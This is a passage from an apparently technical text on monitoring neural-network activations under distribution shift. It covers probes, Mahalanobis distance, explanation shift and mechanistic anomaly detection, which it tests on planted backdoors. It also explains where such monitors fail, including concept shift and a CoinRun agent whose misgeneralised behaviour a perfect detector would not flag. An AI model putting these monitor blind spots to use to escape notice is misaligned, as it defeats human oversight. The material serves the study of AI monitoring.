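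Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse-autoencoder probes with plain ones on 113 classification tasks. For eight of the tasks, they also made shifted test sets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression on the activations generally did better than the sparse-autoencoder probe on the shifted data.

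The researchers considered two explanations for the drop in AUC: the probe might use irrelevant latents, or the relevant latents might themselves fail to generalize. To test the first, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the best. This raised the AUC after the shift by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

The second explanation fitted better. In one task, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Someone who labels a latent "mentions of living rooms" after reading English examples is also generalising from familiar cases.

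Latents did help Kantamneni and colleagues notice shortcuts in their data. In a task of telling machine-written text from human text, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe that relied on this difference would do well on held-out examples from the same data set but fail on human texts that end in a full stop. They could also find the cue by checking which tokens most activated a plain probe.

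### A probe that survived the shift

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much better result for plain probes in 2025. They used 4,046 examples to train probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other data sets and included unfamiliar ways of disguising harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that look harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction. The plain probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data.

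Sparse-autoencoder probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse after the shift, the reverse of what the team had expected. This happened partly because the autoencoder discards information. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations lost only 0.002 AUC on familiar test data, but 0.048 on the shifted data. Testing on familiar data could not have revealed how much the missing information would matter.

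The second uniformity assumption can therefore hold across a substantial shift, but the team had helped it hold by cleaning the data first. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests contained questions, and a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. The researchers presume that their plain probes would have learned such cues too. They could remove only the cues they noticed, so others may remain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) also gives less reason for confidence in plain probes. It tested probes that detect whether a question is answerable. On four new data sets, the plain probes' performance varied widely, and the sparse-autoencoder features had mixed results.

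Building a monitor on features that the model has been shown to use, as Huang and colleagues did, can make the monitor more robust, but this requires a known algorithm for the task.

### Measuring the distance from familiar activations

Other monitors don't try to read a particular property. They ask whether something has changed, which requires no labels for the new data. The simplest records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations on familiar inputs and computes how far a new activation x lies from them:

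distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if familiar activations vary little in that direction. Suppose two activations are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 2 in the first gives a distance of 2, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second gives a distance of 5.

An alarm means that the activations are unusual, which can happen for many innocent reasons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) includes one of these reasons, harder questions, in its test. Its models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector is given only Alice's easy questions in advance, and uses the outputs of probes at every layer to compute distances. It then has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This is realistic because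 people can often check a model's answers only on easy cases.

Choosing an alarm threshold also relies on the uniformity assumption. If 1% of the easy, trusted cases exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate will be 1% only if the scores of new harmless cases have the same distribution. If 30% of the hard but harmless cases also exceed it, the alarm is mostly detecting difficulty.

### Explanation shift

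A change in the data may not matter to the model at all. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare how the model uses its inputs before and after. They start with feature attributions, numbers that divide a prediction among the input features. They use Shapley values, which add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature j is

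aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ),

where aⱼ is the feature's coefficient and μⱼ its average in the training data. The method computes attributions for held-out familiar cases and for new ones, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC of 0.5 means that it found no detectable change. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's own weights indicate which features the model is using differently.

A feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero, so its attribution stays at zero however much the feature changes. The method can also detect changes in how features combine. In one experiment, two features kept their individual distributions but their correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on each feature showed no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the attributions clearly changed (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷) because the model relied on the product of the two features.

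Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then compared attributions in other places in 2018. Puerto Rico differed most, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. An engineer can use this result to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the predictions for Puerto Rico are worse.

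The second classifier's AUC also depends on which changes it can detect. Mougan and colleagues used linear classifiers. If one feature's attributions were spread evenly from −1 to 1 before the shift and from −0.5 to 0.5 after it, a linear classifier would still have an AUC of 0.5, although the feature's influence had halved.

### Did the output arise for the usual reason?

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the problem informally. A network earns a high average reward on a known distribution of inputs, and then earns a high reward on a new input. The problem is to determine whether it did so for the same reasons as before.

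The text illustrates this with a small circuit that takes three positive integers a, b and c and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). The circuit outputs 1 for both (3, 7, 5) and (6, 2, 6), but for different reasons. In the first case, b is the largest number, which is true of about a third of inputs. In the second, a happens to equal c, which is very rare.

A detector only has to tell the two reasons apart, not fully explain either one, but even that is hard in a large network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which latents are active, but not the mechanisms that act on them, which lie in the network's parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) therefore tries detectors based on estimates of how ablating activations would change a yes-or-no answer, as well as detectors based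 on the activations themselves.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* replaces activations with influence. It needs a small trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally, and works as follows:

1. Change the trained weights slightly, many times over.
2. Each time, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as the correct label.
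3. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on the trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that they depend on different parts of the network.

Suppose four different changes to a model's weights give losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If the same changes give losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on a new picture, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1. If they instead give 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is 0, even if the model calls both the new picture and the trusted one aeroplanes.

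The main tests of this method used backdoors, which are hidden rules planted in training, such as "answer 'aeroplane' whenever a small chequerboard appears". Across seven kinds of backdoor and four image data sets, the method averaged 0.93 on a score that rises when the backdoor is blocked and falls when accuracy on ordinary pictures drops. The next best method scored 0.83. On language models, the method's AUC was consistently at least 0.98.

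These results are strong, but planted backdoors are a favourable case for the method. The paper's mathematical explanation is that a backdoor has to use directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would expose it. There is no reason to expect a shortcut that the model uses on every familiar input to lie in those directions. The evidence on out-of-distribution pictures, which the paper calls preliminary, doesn't settle how the method would handle such a shortcut.

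### A harmless alarm and a harmful silence

One example is a model that predicts y as x₁ + x₂, which is exactly right on the old data. In that data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The model ignores a third input, x₃, which has no effect on y. Because the model is so simple, its inputs can stand in for its activations. The table shows what happens after three changes. The first is a counterexample that Mougan and colleagues use to show that attributions can shift while the distribution of predictions stays the same.

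| Change | Distance of the average new case | AUC for explanation shift | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ swap ranges | 4.9 | 1.0 | All correct |
| x₃ rises by 5 standard deviations | 5.0 | 0.5 | All correct |
| The true value becomes x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 0 | 0.5 | All too low by 1 |

In the first row, both diagnostics give a strong warning even though the model makes no errors. They correctly detect that the data have changed and that each input now contributes a different amount, but these changes do not imply a fall in accuracy.

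The last row is a concept shift, which neither diagnostic can detect because activations and attributions depend on the inputs and the model, and neither has changed. Probes can't detect it either. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a day, and a probe flags exactly the 100 that are harmful. The company then changes its rules so that 50 of the other requests also count as harmful. The probe still flags the same 100, which are now two thirds of the harmful requests, and no monitor of the model's internals will show a difference. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' proof that estimating accuracy without labels requires an assumption about the shift.

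Both cases also occur in mechanistic anomaly detection. The circuit's output for (6, 2, 6) is correct, but a perfect detector would still flag it because the reason for it is rare. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example of the opposite case. If the detector's trusted set consists of training levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent's usual reason for running right is whatever it learned in those levels. The agent runs right for the same reason when the coin is somewhere else, so a perfect detector would correctly report that nothing unusual had happened inside the agent.
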